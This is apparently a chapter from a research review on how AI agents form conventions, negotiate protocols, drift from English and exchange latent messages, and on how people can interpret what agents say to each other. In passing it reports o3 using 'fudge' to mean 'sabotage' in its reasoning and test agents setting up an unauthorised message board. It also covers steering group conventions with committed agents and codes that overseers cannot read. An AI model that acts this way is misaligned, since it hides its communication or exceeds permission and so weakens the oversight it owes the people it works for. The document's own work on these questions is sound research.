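Language models can settle on a convention without any change to the models, because the record of earlier rounds in the prompt can serve the same purpose as the urns. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this with the naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. At each step, the program picks two agents at random, and each selects a "name" from a list of letters. Each agent gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt includes its last five rounds, with both players' choices and the points.

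The prompt told each agent to maximise its own points, so the agents had an incentive to match their current partner. But they had no incentive to agree as a group, and the prompt didn't mention that a group existed.

Each of the main experiments used 24 copies of one model and ten letters. In every population, the agents eventually all used the same letter. This took about 15 rounds for Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and longer for the older Llama 2. Populations of up to 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed. These models are now well out of date, and Ashery and colleagues never mixed different models in one population.

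In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents repeated their choice after a first-round success 99.4 percent of the time and switched after a failure 97.3 percent of the time.

### A bias that no single agent shows

In Lewis's game, the two codes are equally likely to be adopted. Llama 3.1 also had no significant preference between Q and M when it had no history, choosing M 50.8 percent of the time. Yet all 40 populations of Llama 3.1 agents ended up with M.

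The bias came from how the model responded to its history. An agent that had failed twice, first playing M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 84.8 percent of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time. By the third round, agents were choosing M about 56 percent of the time overall. An agent that meets M more often succeeds with it more often and repeats it, so a small imbalance can grow until everyone uses M.

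Ashery and colleagues report such a collective bias in all four models, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Llama 3 chose M in all 40 runs and Llama 2 in 36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it in 26, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time. The clear cases show that testing a single agent without history can miss a preference that later determines what the whole group does.

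### How many agents does it take to change a convention?

Ashery and colleagues then started with populations that already agreed on a letter and made some of the agents use the other letter every time, whatever happened. They counted how many of these committed agents it took to convert the rest. M is the "strong" letter here, the one that populations tended to choose on their own:

| Model | Population | Needed to replace M with Q | Needed to replace Q with M |
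|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The threshold depends on both the model and the convention. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without outside pressure, while Llama 2 agents gave up M only when the group pushing for change made up two-thirds of the population. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest to the 25 percent that earlier experiments with people suggested.

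The most alarming result, in which a single agent converted 47 others, is among the least certain. It comes from only three runs with Llama 3 agents, compared with ten for the other models, and those agents remembered three rounds instead of five. With a shorter memory, an agent needs fewer encounters with the new letter to forget the old one. Still, someone who controls a few agents could plausibly change a group's convention just by having them take part and always use a different one.

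### Do language models coin codes of their own?

Ashery's agents settled on the same letter from a set the researchers gave them, but that letter didn't refer to anything. To invent a code, they would have had to give a signal a new meaning, as Foerster's agents did with the light.

A model can also shift the meaning of an existing word. Schoenegger and colleagues cite a report by other researchers that OpenAI's o3 consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its written reasoning. They attribute this to the pressure that training for results puts on a model's language, rather than to any instruction, and argue that messages between agents come under the same pressure. The example gives limited support to that argument, because o3 was writing for itself and not agreeing on a meaning with a partner. The new meaning is also fairly close to the ordinary one, since fudging figures means falsifying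 them. Still, a reader who didn't know o3's usage could easily take the word to mean something milder.

Agents may invent a channel as well as a code. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents set up their own message board without authorisation.

Designers can also have language-model agents send each other their internal numerical states instead of text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 methods of this kind, known as latent communication. The states resemble the real-valued messages that DIAL uses in training, except that these agents keep sending numbers after training. Some of the methods need no training, because the two models are the same or similar enough for the receiver to use the sender's numbers. In those cases, the agents don't have to invent a way of communicating.

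Latent messages can save the time agents spend writing and rereading text, and can preserve alternatives that the sender considered but didn't write down. Liu illustrates the possible gain by comparing about 15 bits for one written token (a word or part of a word) with more than 40,000 for one internal state. But the larger figure measures how much data the state takes up, and much of that data may be useless to the receiver. The loss of readability is more certain, since a person who opens the log finds only numbers.

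## Does a learned protocol survive new partners and changed conditions?

A protocol that agents learned together usually fails when one of them is paired with an agent from another team, because much of the protocol consists of arbitrary choices that the other team made differently. Researchers can prevent some of these failures by training agents to avoid arbitrary choices. Agents that run on language models can also write a new protocol when the old one stops working. But few published tests change the conditions much after the agents have settled on a protocol.

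### Why learning together is unstable

In a team, the result of an agent's action depends partly on what the others do. If everyone can see the whole state $s$, the chance that agent $i$'s action $a_i$ leads to state $s'$ is

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions and $\pi_{-i}$ for their policies. The last term depends only on the warehouse, or whatever the environment is, and doesn't change. The policies change with every round of training, so agent $i$'s past experience goes out of date.

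Suppose a warehouse robot has learned that signal A makes its partner turn back 80 percent of the time. If further training lowers this to 40 percent, the robot's estimate is wrong even though nothing in the warehouse has changed. Corrections can also cancel out. If the sender uses A for a blocked aisle but the receiver drives on when it gets A, either robot could solve the problem by swapping its code, but if both swap after the same collision, they still disagree.

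Conditions also change in factories. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* lists machines that alter their own behaviour, along with new products and wear, among the reasons factory control is hard. It adds that learned policies may need retraining after a substantial change.

The usual remedy is to train the whole team in one program and then keep the policies fixed. Each agent can then rely on its partners' behavior, but it has learned only how those particular partners behave.

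### Good with friends, bad with strangers

Researchers call it self-play when agents train and play with the same partners. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. If $\pi$ and $\rho$ are two separately trained pairs, and the raised numbers mark the two roles in the game, the cross-play score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(\pi^1, \rho^2) + J(\rho^1, \pi^2)\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, treat a large gap between self-play and cross-play scores as a sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions.

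Agents can score far lower with new partners than with the ones they trained with. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured this in Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate to build five coloured stacks in the right order, for up to 25 points. Players see each other's cards but not their own, so they depend on a limited supply of hints about colour and number. Agents trained with a leading method of the time averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. One agent hinted at a certain colour to make its partner discard the first card, but a partner from another run took the hint as a signal to play the second card.

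### The lever game

Hu and colleagues use a much smaller game to explain the problem. Two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they choose the same one. They earn 1 point for matching on any of the first nine levers and 0.9 for matching on the tenth.

A pair trained by self-play settles on one of the nine better levers, say lever 4, and earns 1 point every time, so it has no reason to choose the tenth lever, which earns 0.9. Another pair might settle on lever 7. If each pair's choice is random, players from different pairs match with probability 1/9 and earn 0.11 points on average. If both had learned to pull the tenth lever, they would earn 0.9.

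Mixing the two approaches doesn't help. If each player pulls the tenth lever with probability $p$ and otherwise picks one of the nine at random, their average reward is

$$0.9p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{9}.$$

This comes to 0.11 when $p=0$, about 0.25 when $p=0.5$, and 0.9 when $p=1$. The tenth lever is best because both players can identify it without prior agreement, and it would still be best if it paid only 0.12.

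### How Other-Play works

Other-Play changes training so that agents learn to pull the tenth lever. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the game unchanged. Here, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers' labels is a symmetry. In every training round, the program randomly reshuffles these labels separately for each agent. An agent that always pulls "lever 4" will then usually fail to match its partner, because the partner's lever 4 is probably a different lever. The tenth lever is the same for both agents, so only pulling that lever reliably earns a reward.

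In symbols, self-play looks for the policies with the highest $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, while Other-Play looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a relabelling drawn at random from the list.

In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them. They trained twelve agents with each of four methods:

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with stranger |
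|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard with a prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Standard with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The prediction task required agents to judge whether each of their cards was playable, which encouraged them to rely on facts about the game. Adding Other-Play barely reduced performance with familiar partners.

Other-Play also seemed to help agents play with people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, averaging 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with self-play. The sample is small, but the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three.

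### Where Other-Play fails

Other-Play can remove only the arbitrary choices that the designer has listed. *OvercookedV2* (2025), which tests agents in a cooking game, points out that the game's symmetries differ between kitchen layouts, so no single list covers every layout. A firm that deploys robots in many warehouses would have the same problem.

Some private conventions also survive the shuffling. One of Hu and colleagues' Hanabi agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping colours doesn't disrupt this rule, because it treats them all alike, but a new partner still wouldn't know it.

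Other-Play may also find several solutions that work equally well but are incompatible with each other. For example, two players might try to choose the same one of two identical levers in each of two rounds, with both seeing the first result. If they match in round one, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Neither rule depends on the levers' names, but a player who repeats won't match a partner who switches. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) proves that Other-Play falls short in a two-stage lever game unless training always leads to the same class of equivalent strategies. It proposes adding a tie-breaking rule.

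Finally, the partner has to use Other-Play too, because an agent that pulls the tenth lever earns nothing with a partner that learned to pull lever 4.

The two makers don't seem to need identical software. Wolski and colleagues trained agents with 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in details such as network design and learning schedule. They discarded eleven because the agents played badly even with their own partners. In the remaining versions, agents that hadn't trained together scored 4.89 on average when they came from the same version and 4.85 when they came from different versions. But one team produced all the versions from the same basic learning method and tested them in a single game. Independent firms' software would probably differ more.

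### Ad hoc teamwork: learning about a partner on the job

Other-Play agents fix their policies before they meet. In ad hoc teamwork, a problem that Stone and colleagues defined in 2010, an agent may adapt while working with its teammates. Davidson and colleagues summarise the aim as an agent that can work efficiently and robustly with previously unknown teammates on tasks they can all contribute to. The teammates don't have to be designed to work with unfamiliar agents.

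*RecBayes* (2025) divides the problem in two. An agent may recognise a team or task it already knows, or it may have to adapt to an unfamiliar one without time to train from scratch. Recognition can be quick. Suppose a robot's partner comes from one of two makers, and both are equally likely. Robots from the first maker send A for a blocked aisle 90 percent of the time, and robots from the second do so 10 percent of the time. After the partner has sent A for two blocked aisles, the probability that it comes from the first maker is

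$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^2}{0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2} \approx 98.8\%.$$

The same calculation is misleading if the partner comes from a third maker, because it divides all the probability between the two it knows.

Language models can help with recognition because they can interpret a short description of behaviour. Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *ReCollab*, had a model classify partners in the cooking game Overcooked from features of their recent moves. Retrieving examples of similar behaviour consistently improved the agent's adaptation across kitchen layouts. In *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), a language model predicts upcoming household tasks, and the agent corrects the predictions using its knowledge of the home. The researchers tested this in a simulated home with up to three agents and a human.

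Testing with real people is slow, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides stand-ins for human Hanabi players, built from more than 100,000 human games. One of the agents it compares runs on the language model DeepSeek-R1.

### Can language models coordinate without talking first?

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that when language models choose a convention without discussing it, they often choose different ones, even though they have learned from much of the same human writing.

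In their main test, the first player sees either a cat or a dog, and the second tries to guess which. The first player can switch on a light without penalty, remove a wall so that the second player sees the animal, or quit and earn 1 point. Removing the wall loses 5 points. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, but the second player can decline to guess and earn 0.5.

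Players with an agreed code would earn 10 points every time by using the light, but two strangers have no such code. If the first player uses the light to signal which animal it is and the second guesses from the signal, they earn $10q - 10(1-q)$ on average, where $q$ is the chance that they use the same code. At $q = 0.5$ this is zero. Removing the wall guarantees $10 - 5 = 5$ points, so using the light is better only if $q$ is above 0.75.

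The agents were told in the prompt that their scores would come from play with other agents, but most pairs still scored well below 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro consistently lit the lamp for a cat, a code that worked when it played with a copy of itself. It wrote that neither code was inherently better but settled on one anyway. GPT-5.2, as the second player, described the opposite code as the natural one and guessed "dog".

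Larger models weren't reliably better. The small Qwen3-14B correctly removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking lit the lamp whichever animal it saw. Results for newer models were mixed. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

Telling GPT-5.2 in the prompt that its partner was a copy of itself didn't help. It removed the wall about 5 percent of the time, down from 75 percent. The rest of the time it lit the lamp for both animals, so the light gave its partner no information. In the wider set of tests, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in seven of nine games.

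To fix this, Hayler and colleagues give both agents the same short statement of general coordination principles in advance. With it, pairs consistently removed the wall and earned their 5 points. Like Other-Play, this works only if the agents' makers agree on something beforehand, though they don't have to foresee the particular game. The agents also can't talk to each other in these games. If they could exchange even one sentence, they could agree on what the light means.

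### Agora: agents that write their own protocols

Agents that can talk can also negotiate a protocol for later use. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, designed a system called Agora for this. It responds to what they call a trilemma between three qualities:

- Versatility: agents can exchange many kinds of message.
- Efficiency: running the agents and sending messages costs little.
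- Portability: developers need little effort to support the protocol.

A fixed interface for bank data is efficient and fairly easy to adopt, but it handles only banking. Formal vocabularies can cover almost any subject, but developers have to program each agent to use them. Ordinary language is versatile and needs hardly any programming, but every message requires a costly run of a language model and may be ambiguous.

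Marro and colleagues argue from examples like these and don't prove that the conflict is unavoidable. Their solution is to use different methods for different exchanges. Agents use ordinary language for rare requests and existing standards for very common ones. In between, they write their own protocols:

1. Two agents that often exchange the same kind of request agree on a format and describe it in a plain-text protocol document.
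2. Software computes a hash of the document, a short code that serves as its identifier. Later messages include the hash and an address where the recipient can find the document.
3. A recipient that has a program for this protocol runs it. Otherwise, its language model reads the document and handles the request.
4. If such requests keep coming, the language model writes a program to handle them.
5. If the program fails, the agents go back to ordinary language.

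The hash lets agents check that they have the same document without a central office to assign names. It can't ensure that they interpret the document the same way, so two firms could still disagree about what "urgent" means.

### A hundred agents in 2024

Marro and colleagues demonstrated Agora with 85 assistants and 15 service agents, such as a taxi firm and a restaurant. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now superseded. An assistant looked for an existing protocol after three similar exchanges with a service and negotiated a new one after five. The network handled 1,000 requests for $7.67, against $36.23 when the agents used only ordinary language.

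Nearly half of Agora's cost went on finding and creating protocols: 22 percent on checking whether existing ones were suitable, 17 percent on writing programs and 6 percent on negotiation. Ordinary-language exchanges accounted for most of the rest.

The paper presents a food delivery chain as an emergent protocol. The restaurant's agent requested a driver from a delivery service, which checked the traffic with a third agent. No agent had information about the whole chain. However, the researchers had set up the links between agents, so the agents worked out how to communicate but not whom to contact.

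The demonstration is better evidence about cost than about adaptation. Every request needed only one round of communication, and some tools were mock-ups. Marro and colleagues claim that Agora handles changes in members and interfaces well, but they don't report a run in which a service changed its terms or a new firm replaced an old one.

Agora has since become a standard point of comparison. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) analyses it alongside MCP, A2A and ANP. Sander and colleagues include it among nine actively maintained protocols. Most of the nine offer a choice of predefined message formats, but two let agents negotiate formats while running. Sander and colleagues doubt that any single protocol will achieve all three qualities and expect several to work together in layers.

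### When does a new protocol pay for itself?

A protocol saves money only if agents use it often enough before it needs replacing. Suppose an exchange costs 2 cents in ordinary language and 0.1 cent in code, and writing the protocol and its programs costs 50 cents. Each coded exchange saves 1.9 cents, so the number of exchanges $n$ needed to recover the cost is

$$n > \frac{50}{2 - 0.1} \approx 26.3.$$

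The protocol therefore pays from the 27th exchange. If the agents have to rewrite it every 20 exchanges, it never does:

| Exchanges | Ordinary language | Protocol, including 50 cents to write it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 cents | 52 cents |
| 26 | 52 cents | 52.6 cents |
| 27 | 54 cents | 52.7 cents |
| 100 | 200 cents | 60 cents |

Cheaper language models don't necessarily help, because if all three costs fall by half, the protocol still saves money only from the 27th exchange. Reducing the cost of rewriting the protocol does help. With a change every 20 exchanges, a protocol is worthwhile if each rewrite costs less than 38 cents.

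In Marro and colleagues' two-agent weather example, negotiating and programming a protocol cost 4.3 cents, and an ordinary exchange cost 2 cents. If an exchange handled by the resulting code is practically free, the protocol saves money from the third use. But weather queries need about the simplest kind of protocol, and one for orders with delivery terms and exceptions would take longer to negotiate.

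The calculation also leaves out the cost of noticing a change too late. Suppose the hinge supplier stops selling single hinges and starts selling boxes of ten. An order for 400 still has the right format, so the program doesn't fail and the agents don't return to ordinary language. The furniture maker could get 4,000 hinges again, this time because of a protocol that used to be correct. Regular checks, like recertifying terms as described earlier, would reduce this risk but add to the cost.

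### Protocols that a language model designs for other agents

Language models can also design messages for agents that learn from reward. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) present such a method, called LMAC:

1. A language model receives a description of the task and of what each agent can observe. It writes a program that turns the agents' observations into messages.
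2. A separate network tries to reconstruct the whole situation from each agent's own observations and the messages it received.
3. The language model gets the results and adds information that agents were missing.
4. It then revises the program again to help agents that still know less than others.
5. The agents learn to act by reinforcement learning, using the finished protocol. The language model plays no further part.

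In one scenario from the computer game StarCraft II, a scout can see an enemy that its ten teammates have to attack together. The first version of the scout's message gave the enemy's position relative to the scout, which was of little use to teammates who didn't know where the scout was. The first revision added clues to the scout's location, and the second added a common reference point and labels for the teammates. Across four such scenarios, the average win rate rose from 68.5 percent with the first version to 82.9 percent with the last.

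A harder benchmark changes the units and their starting positions at random in every game:

| Method | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 61.7% | 48.4% | 34.8% |
| Agents send all their observations | 18.4% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Best earlier method with messages | 63.8% | 51.9% | 38.8% |
| LMAC | 67.9% | 58.0% | 42.2% |

LMAC did best with all three armies, though its lead over earlier methods is close to the variation between training runs. Sending everything was much worse than sending nothing, probably because agents struggled to find the useful information. Agents train on the same random mixture they face in the test, so this benchmark measures how well they handle variety rather than how well they handle a change after training.

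Bae and colleagues ran a small test of changed conditions. They designed a protocol for one StarCraft scenario, then either swapped the starting positions or reduced how far units could see. The win rate fell from 75.2 percent to 73.4 and 74.2 percent, differences small enough to be due to chance. The task and unit types stayed the same, and the paper doesn't specify whether the agents trained again in the altered versions. The main comparisons all use teams that trained together, so they can't show how an LMAC agent would perform with partners it hadn't trained with.

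The program that Bae and colleagues print for the scout scenario assumes exactly eleven agents and treats the last one on the list as the scout, so adding a teammate or changing the order would probably require new code. The language model could write that code quickly and cheaply, since a full design costs about 23 cents and takes the model under two minutes, but training the agents to use a protocol took nearly nine hours in the same scenario.

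## Can people follow what agents say to each other?

People can read most of what language-model agents write to each other, but they can't tell from a message what the receiving agent did with it. In a long record, they often can't find the message that caused a failure. Agents that invent their own codes or exchange internal numbers are harder to follow because someone has to decode their messages first.

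In the earlier hinge order, anyone can read "We need 400 hinges by Friday", but the sentence doesn't show that the supplier's agent took 400 to mean boxes, which is why 4,000 hinges arrived. If the two agents exchanged a thousand messages that month, someone also has to find this one. Following agents therefore depends on whether people can read their messages, whether the messages show why the agents actually acted as they did, and whether anyone can find the message that mattered. Improving one of these may not improve the others.

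### What makes an invented code readable?

Agents that learn to signal through methods such as RIAL and DIAL use symbols whose meanings no person chose. Their messages are much easier to translate if the parts keep their meaning from one message to the next, a property called compositionality. In English, "red" means the same in "red circle" and "red square". Someone who understands those two phrases and "blue circle" can understand "blue square" the first time they see it.

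The standard measure of this is topographic similarity, which tests whether similar meanings get similar messages. Here are two codes for the same four objects:

| Object | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | AC | AC |
| Red square | AD | BD |
| Blue circle | BC | BC |
| Blue square | BD | AD |

For each pair of objects, count how many properties differ, then how many symbols you would have to change to turn one message into the other:

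| Pair | Difference in meaning | Difference in code 1 | Difference in code 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between the column for meaning and the column for the code:

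$$\text{topsim} = \rho\big(d_{\text{meaning}}(x_i, x_j),\; d_{\text{message}}(m_i, m_j)\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j.$$

Code 1 scores 1, the maximum, and code 2 scores −0.5.

Both codes identify every object, so two agents could succeed equally well with either. In code 2, however, A means red before C and blue before D. The second symbol in code 2 always gives the shape, so a person could read half of every message, but the score doesn't show this. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) added measures for such patterns. One, positional disentanglement, checks whether the symbol in each position gives information about only one property. On this measure, code 1 scores 1 and code 2 scores 0.5.

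### Do agents invent structured codes?

They usually don't, unless the designer leaves them little choice. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, used a game with 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent sees the object. The other has to find out two of its properties, such as colour and shape, by sending one symbol in each of two rounds and getting one back each time. The researchers kept a fifth of the objects out of training and tried three settings:

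| Symbols available | What the agents did | Both properties right on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 64 for questions, 64 for answers | The answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols | 25.6% |
| 3 for questions, 12 for answers | Answers changed their meaning with the question and the round | 38.5% |
| 3 for questions, 4 for answers, and no memory for the answering agent | Each question symbol stood for one property, and each answer symbol for one value of it | 74.4% |

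In all three settings, the agents were right every time on the objects they had trained with, so training scores couldn't be used to tell which code a person could read. The third code was readable because the agents had too few symbols to form any other kind of code and the answering agent couldn't tell the rounds apart.

Agents do not seem to need a structured code to deal with new objects. Chaabouni and colleagues used a game where the sender describes an object and the receiver has to reconstruct all its properties. With enough variety among the objects, agents described new combinations almost perfectly. Accuracy on new combinations was significantly related to any of the three measures of structure in only four of 141 versions of the game. In one version, codes with more than 98 percent accuracy had topographic similarities anywhere from 0.11 to 0.64. Chaabouni and colleagues suspect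 that earlier failures with new objects came partly from worlds with few objects, and Kottur's had only 64. According to *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022), other researchers wrote the messages by hand instead of training a sender, and found that codes without this structure sometimes did better than codes with it.

One of the codes described two properties with three symbols. The third symbol mostly gave the first property, the second symbol mostly gave the other, and the first symbol resolved ambiguities in either. When the researchers scrambled the first symbol, the receiver got both properties right only 61 percent of the time. A person with a dictionary for only the second and third symbols would probably do no better.

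When Chaabouni and colleagues froze the senders and trained new receivers from scratch, the receivers learned structured codes faster. Learning speed correlated with positional disentanglement, a measure of structure, at 0.87 for receivers of the original design and 0.35 for receivers with a different kind of network. A firm that expects to replace its agents therefore has reason to want a structured code, even if nobody intends to read it. According to *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, designers can encourage structure by limiting the capacity of the agents or the channel, or by having agents simulate how others would understand them.

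### Extracting the rules of a code automatically

Decoding by hand is slow even if the code has structure. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, automate part of the work. In their experiments, a speaker and a listener play a reference game with pictures. Their program, ASRD, needs the speaker's messages and a list of each picture's properties:

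1. It groups the messages by one property, such as colour.
2. Within each group, it looks for positions where every message has the same symbol.
3. If several positions vary together, it treats their symbols as one combination.
4. It discards positions that have the same symbol in all the groups, since these can't distinguish one value from another.

In code 1 above, the red objects have the messages AC and AD, and the blue ones have BC and BD. The first symbol is always A for red and B for blue, so the program finds a rule for colour. In code 2, the red objects have AC and BD, which have no symbols in common. The program would find the rule for shape but none for colour.

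The first test of ASRD used drawings of two shapes. With one speaker design, seven of the ten symbols in each message never changed. The other three were all 10 if both shapes were filled in but different from each other, though the message didn't identify which shape was which. None of the patterns revealed whether one shape was above or beside the other. Learning what agents leave out is useful, but these agents communicated badly in any case. The listeners chose the right drawing only 24 percent of the time with this design, and 36 percent with the best one.

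On photographs, the listeners were correct about 95 percent of the time, but the codes had almost no topographic similarity. In one speaker's messages, a long combination of symbols meant skateboarding, but its parts had no meaning of their own. Rules like this are like dictionary entries and don't help anyone understand the next message. In these experiments, the method therefore revealed the most about the agents that were worst at communicating.

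Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge that ASRD may struggle with such codes and that it depends on well-structured data. Someone also has to list the relevant properties in advance, so the program can't discover that agents are communicating about something nobody thought of. For the drawings, the researchers also dropped any message making up less than 15 percent of a speaker's messages for the same combination of shapes and position. Dropping rare messages makes sense for learning a code's normal rules, but a supervisor may be looking for those messages.

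### Why agents drift away from English

Agents that start out using English can gradually depart from human usage, a change called language drift. This can happen when training rewards only the result of a task, because the score doesn't favour ordinary English. Suppose two agents earn points for the deals they make. If one writes "hinge hinge hinge" to ask for three boxes and the other responds correctly, they earn as many points as they would with a proper sentence. Because both agents keep learning, each can adapt to the other's odd habits, and training then reinforces those habits.

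The best-known case comes from Facebook. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) describes programs that learned to negotiate from a large collection of human dialogues. They negotiated much better when the researchers trained them to reach their goals as well as to imitate people, but this also gave them an incentive to depart from English. The paper lists making the language more varied "without diverging from human language" as future work.

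Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) explains that the researchers had only reprogrammed an experiment that was never part of a Facebook product, although some of the news coverage described a company that had pulled the plug on machines with a secret language. In eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, a spokesperson said they did so because the private language wasn't what they wanted to study and was affecting their results. The Independent quotes one of the researchers, Mike Lewis, as saying that "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". The bots' language did drift, but the cause was ordinary and the researchers could correct it by changing the training.

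GibberLink, from February 2025, is different because no drift took place. In a widely shared video, one voice assistant phones another to book a hotel for a wedding. Once they establish that both are AI agents, they switch from English to beeps. Two software engineers, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, had built the demonstration at a hackathon and programmed the agents to switch when they recognised another AI, but many viewers thought the assistants had come up with this themselves. The beeps carried text through ggwave, an existing open-source program for sending data by sound. A person listening couldn't follow the conversation, but anyone with the same program could turn the beeps back into words.

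### What it takes to keep agents readable

The remedy for drift is to make human language part of what the agents learn from. In general terms, training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{language}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ falls as the agents do better at their task, $L_{\text{language}}$ falls as their messages come closer to human usage, and $\lambda$ sets how much usage counts. If $\lambda$ is zero, the agents are free to drift.

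Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, get their examples of human usage from language models. Their method, LangGround, first has language-model agents play a text version of the task and records what they write in each situation. Other agents then learn the task by reward, sending each other lists of numbers. An extra term pulls each list towards the numerical representation of what a language-model agent wrote in the same situation:

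$$L_{\text{language}} = \sum_t \sum_i \big[1 - \cos(c_t^i,\; D(o_t^i, a_t^i))\big].$$

Here $c_t^i$ is agent $i$'s message at time $t$, and $D(o_t^i, a_t^i)$ represents the recorded sentence for what the agent observed and did. If the two lists point in the same direction, their cosine is 1 and the term is zero. To read a message, a person looks up the recorded sentence closest to it.

Li and colleagues report that this maintained task performance and helped the agents learn to communicate sooner. But the look-up always produces a sentence, however poorly it fits, and the numbers may contain details that the sentence lacks. If the collection has no example for a situation, the agents aren't trained to make their messages resemble English in that situation.

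In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025), agents send each other actual words. In one task, four agents on a grid have to catch two prey, and each agent sees only the squares around it. A hand-written program describes what an agent sees in a tiny language, with phrases such as "Prey North". As the agents learn to hunt, they also learn to produce and interpret these descriptions.

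These agents ended up doing better than agents with invented codes on all five of the researchers' tasks. Their messages were also short, averaging 1.19 words or word-like units, whereas the invented codes used two or four decimal numbers. The agents also beat a method modelled on LangGround, which on one task did about as badly as agents that couldn't communicate. Toquebiau and colleagues used their own version of that method, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an independent test would be.

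The language lessons helped in ways that had little to do with readability. Agents that learned the language but couldn't send messages still did better than silent agents that hadn't, probably because the lessons drew their attention to what mattered, such as where the prey was. Agents that sent everything they saw did worse than all the agents that sent words.

Agents with the taught language also worked better with teammates they had not trained with. In teams of agents from up to four separate training runs, their success rate fell only moderately and remained the highest of all the methods. The success rate of the LangGround-style agents fell about as much as that of agents with a purely invented code, although Li and colleagues had reported that their agents could work with unseen teammates.

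On these small tasks, agents could use readable messages without performing worse. But people had to write a program that produces the right description for every observation and adapt it to each new task. The range of messages was also narrower. For example, an agent that can report only the prey's location can't warn its partners about a hole in the floor. Richer language takes longer to send and process, and for factory control, *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* recommends it only if bandwidth and response times allow.

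Du, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* that doing the task well, communicating efficiently and being readable are in a fundamental three-way conflict. Their method compresses messages into a set of symbols, then uses text from a language model to align the symbols with human concepts. This might save designers from writing descriptions by hand, but the messages are still only as readable as the alignment is accurate.

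### Messages without words

In latent communication, language-model agents pass each other internal numbers instead of words. A language model processes text in many layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. It also stores other numbers for each token in a key-value cache, which lets it refer back to earlier text without processing it again.

When one agent writes to another, the sender's model generates the message one token at a time, and the receiver's model then processes those tokens to build its own cache. Both models have to process the message, so Liu estimates that sending text takes roughly twice as much computation as generating it alone. In latent communication, the sender's program passes on hidden states or the cache itself, and the receiver's model continues as though it had already processed the text. This saves some of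 that computation, though the sender still has to compute the states it passes on.

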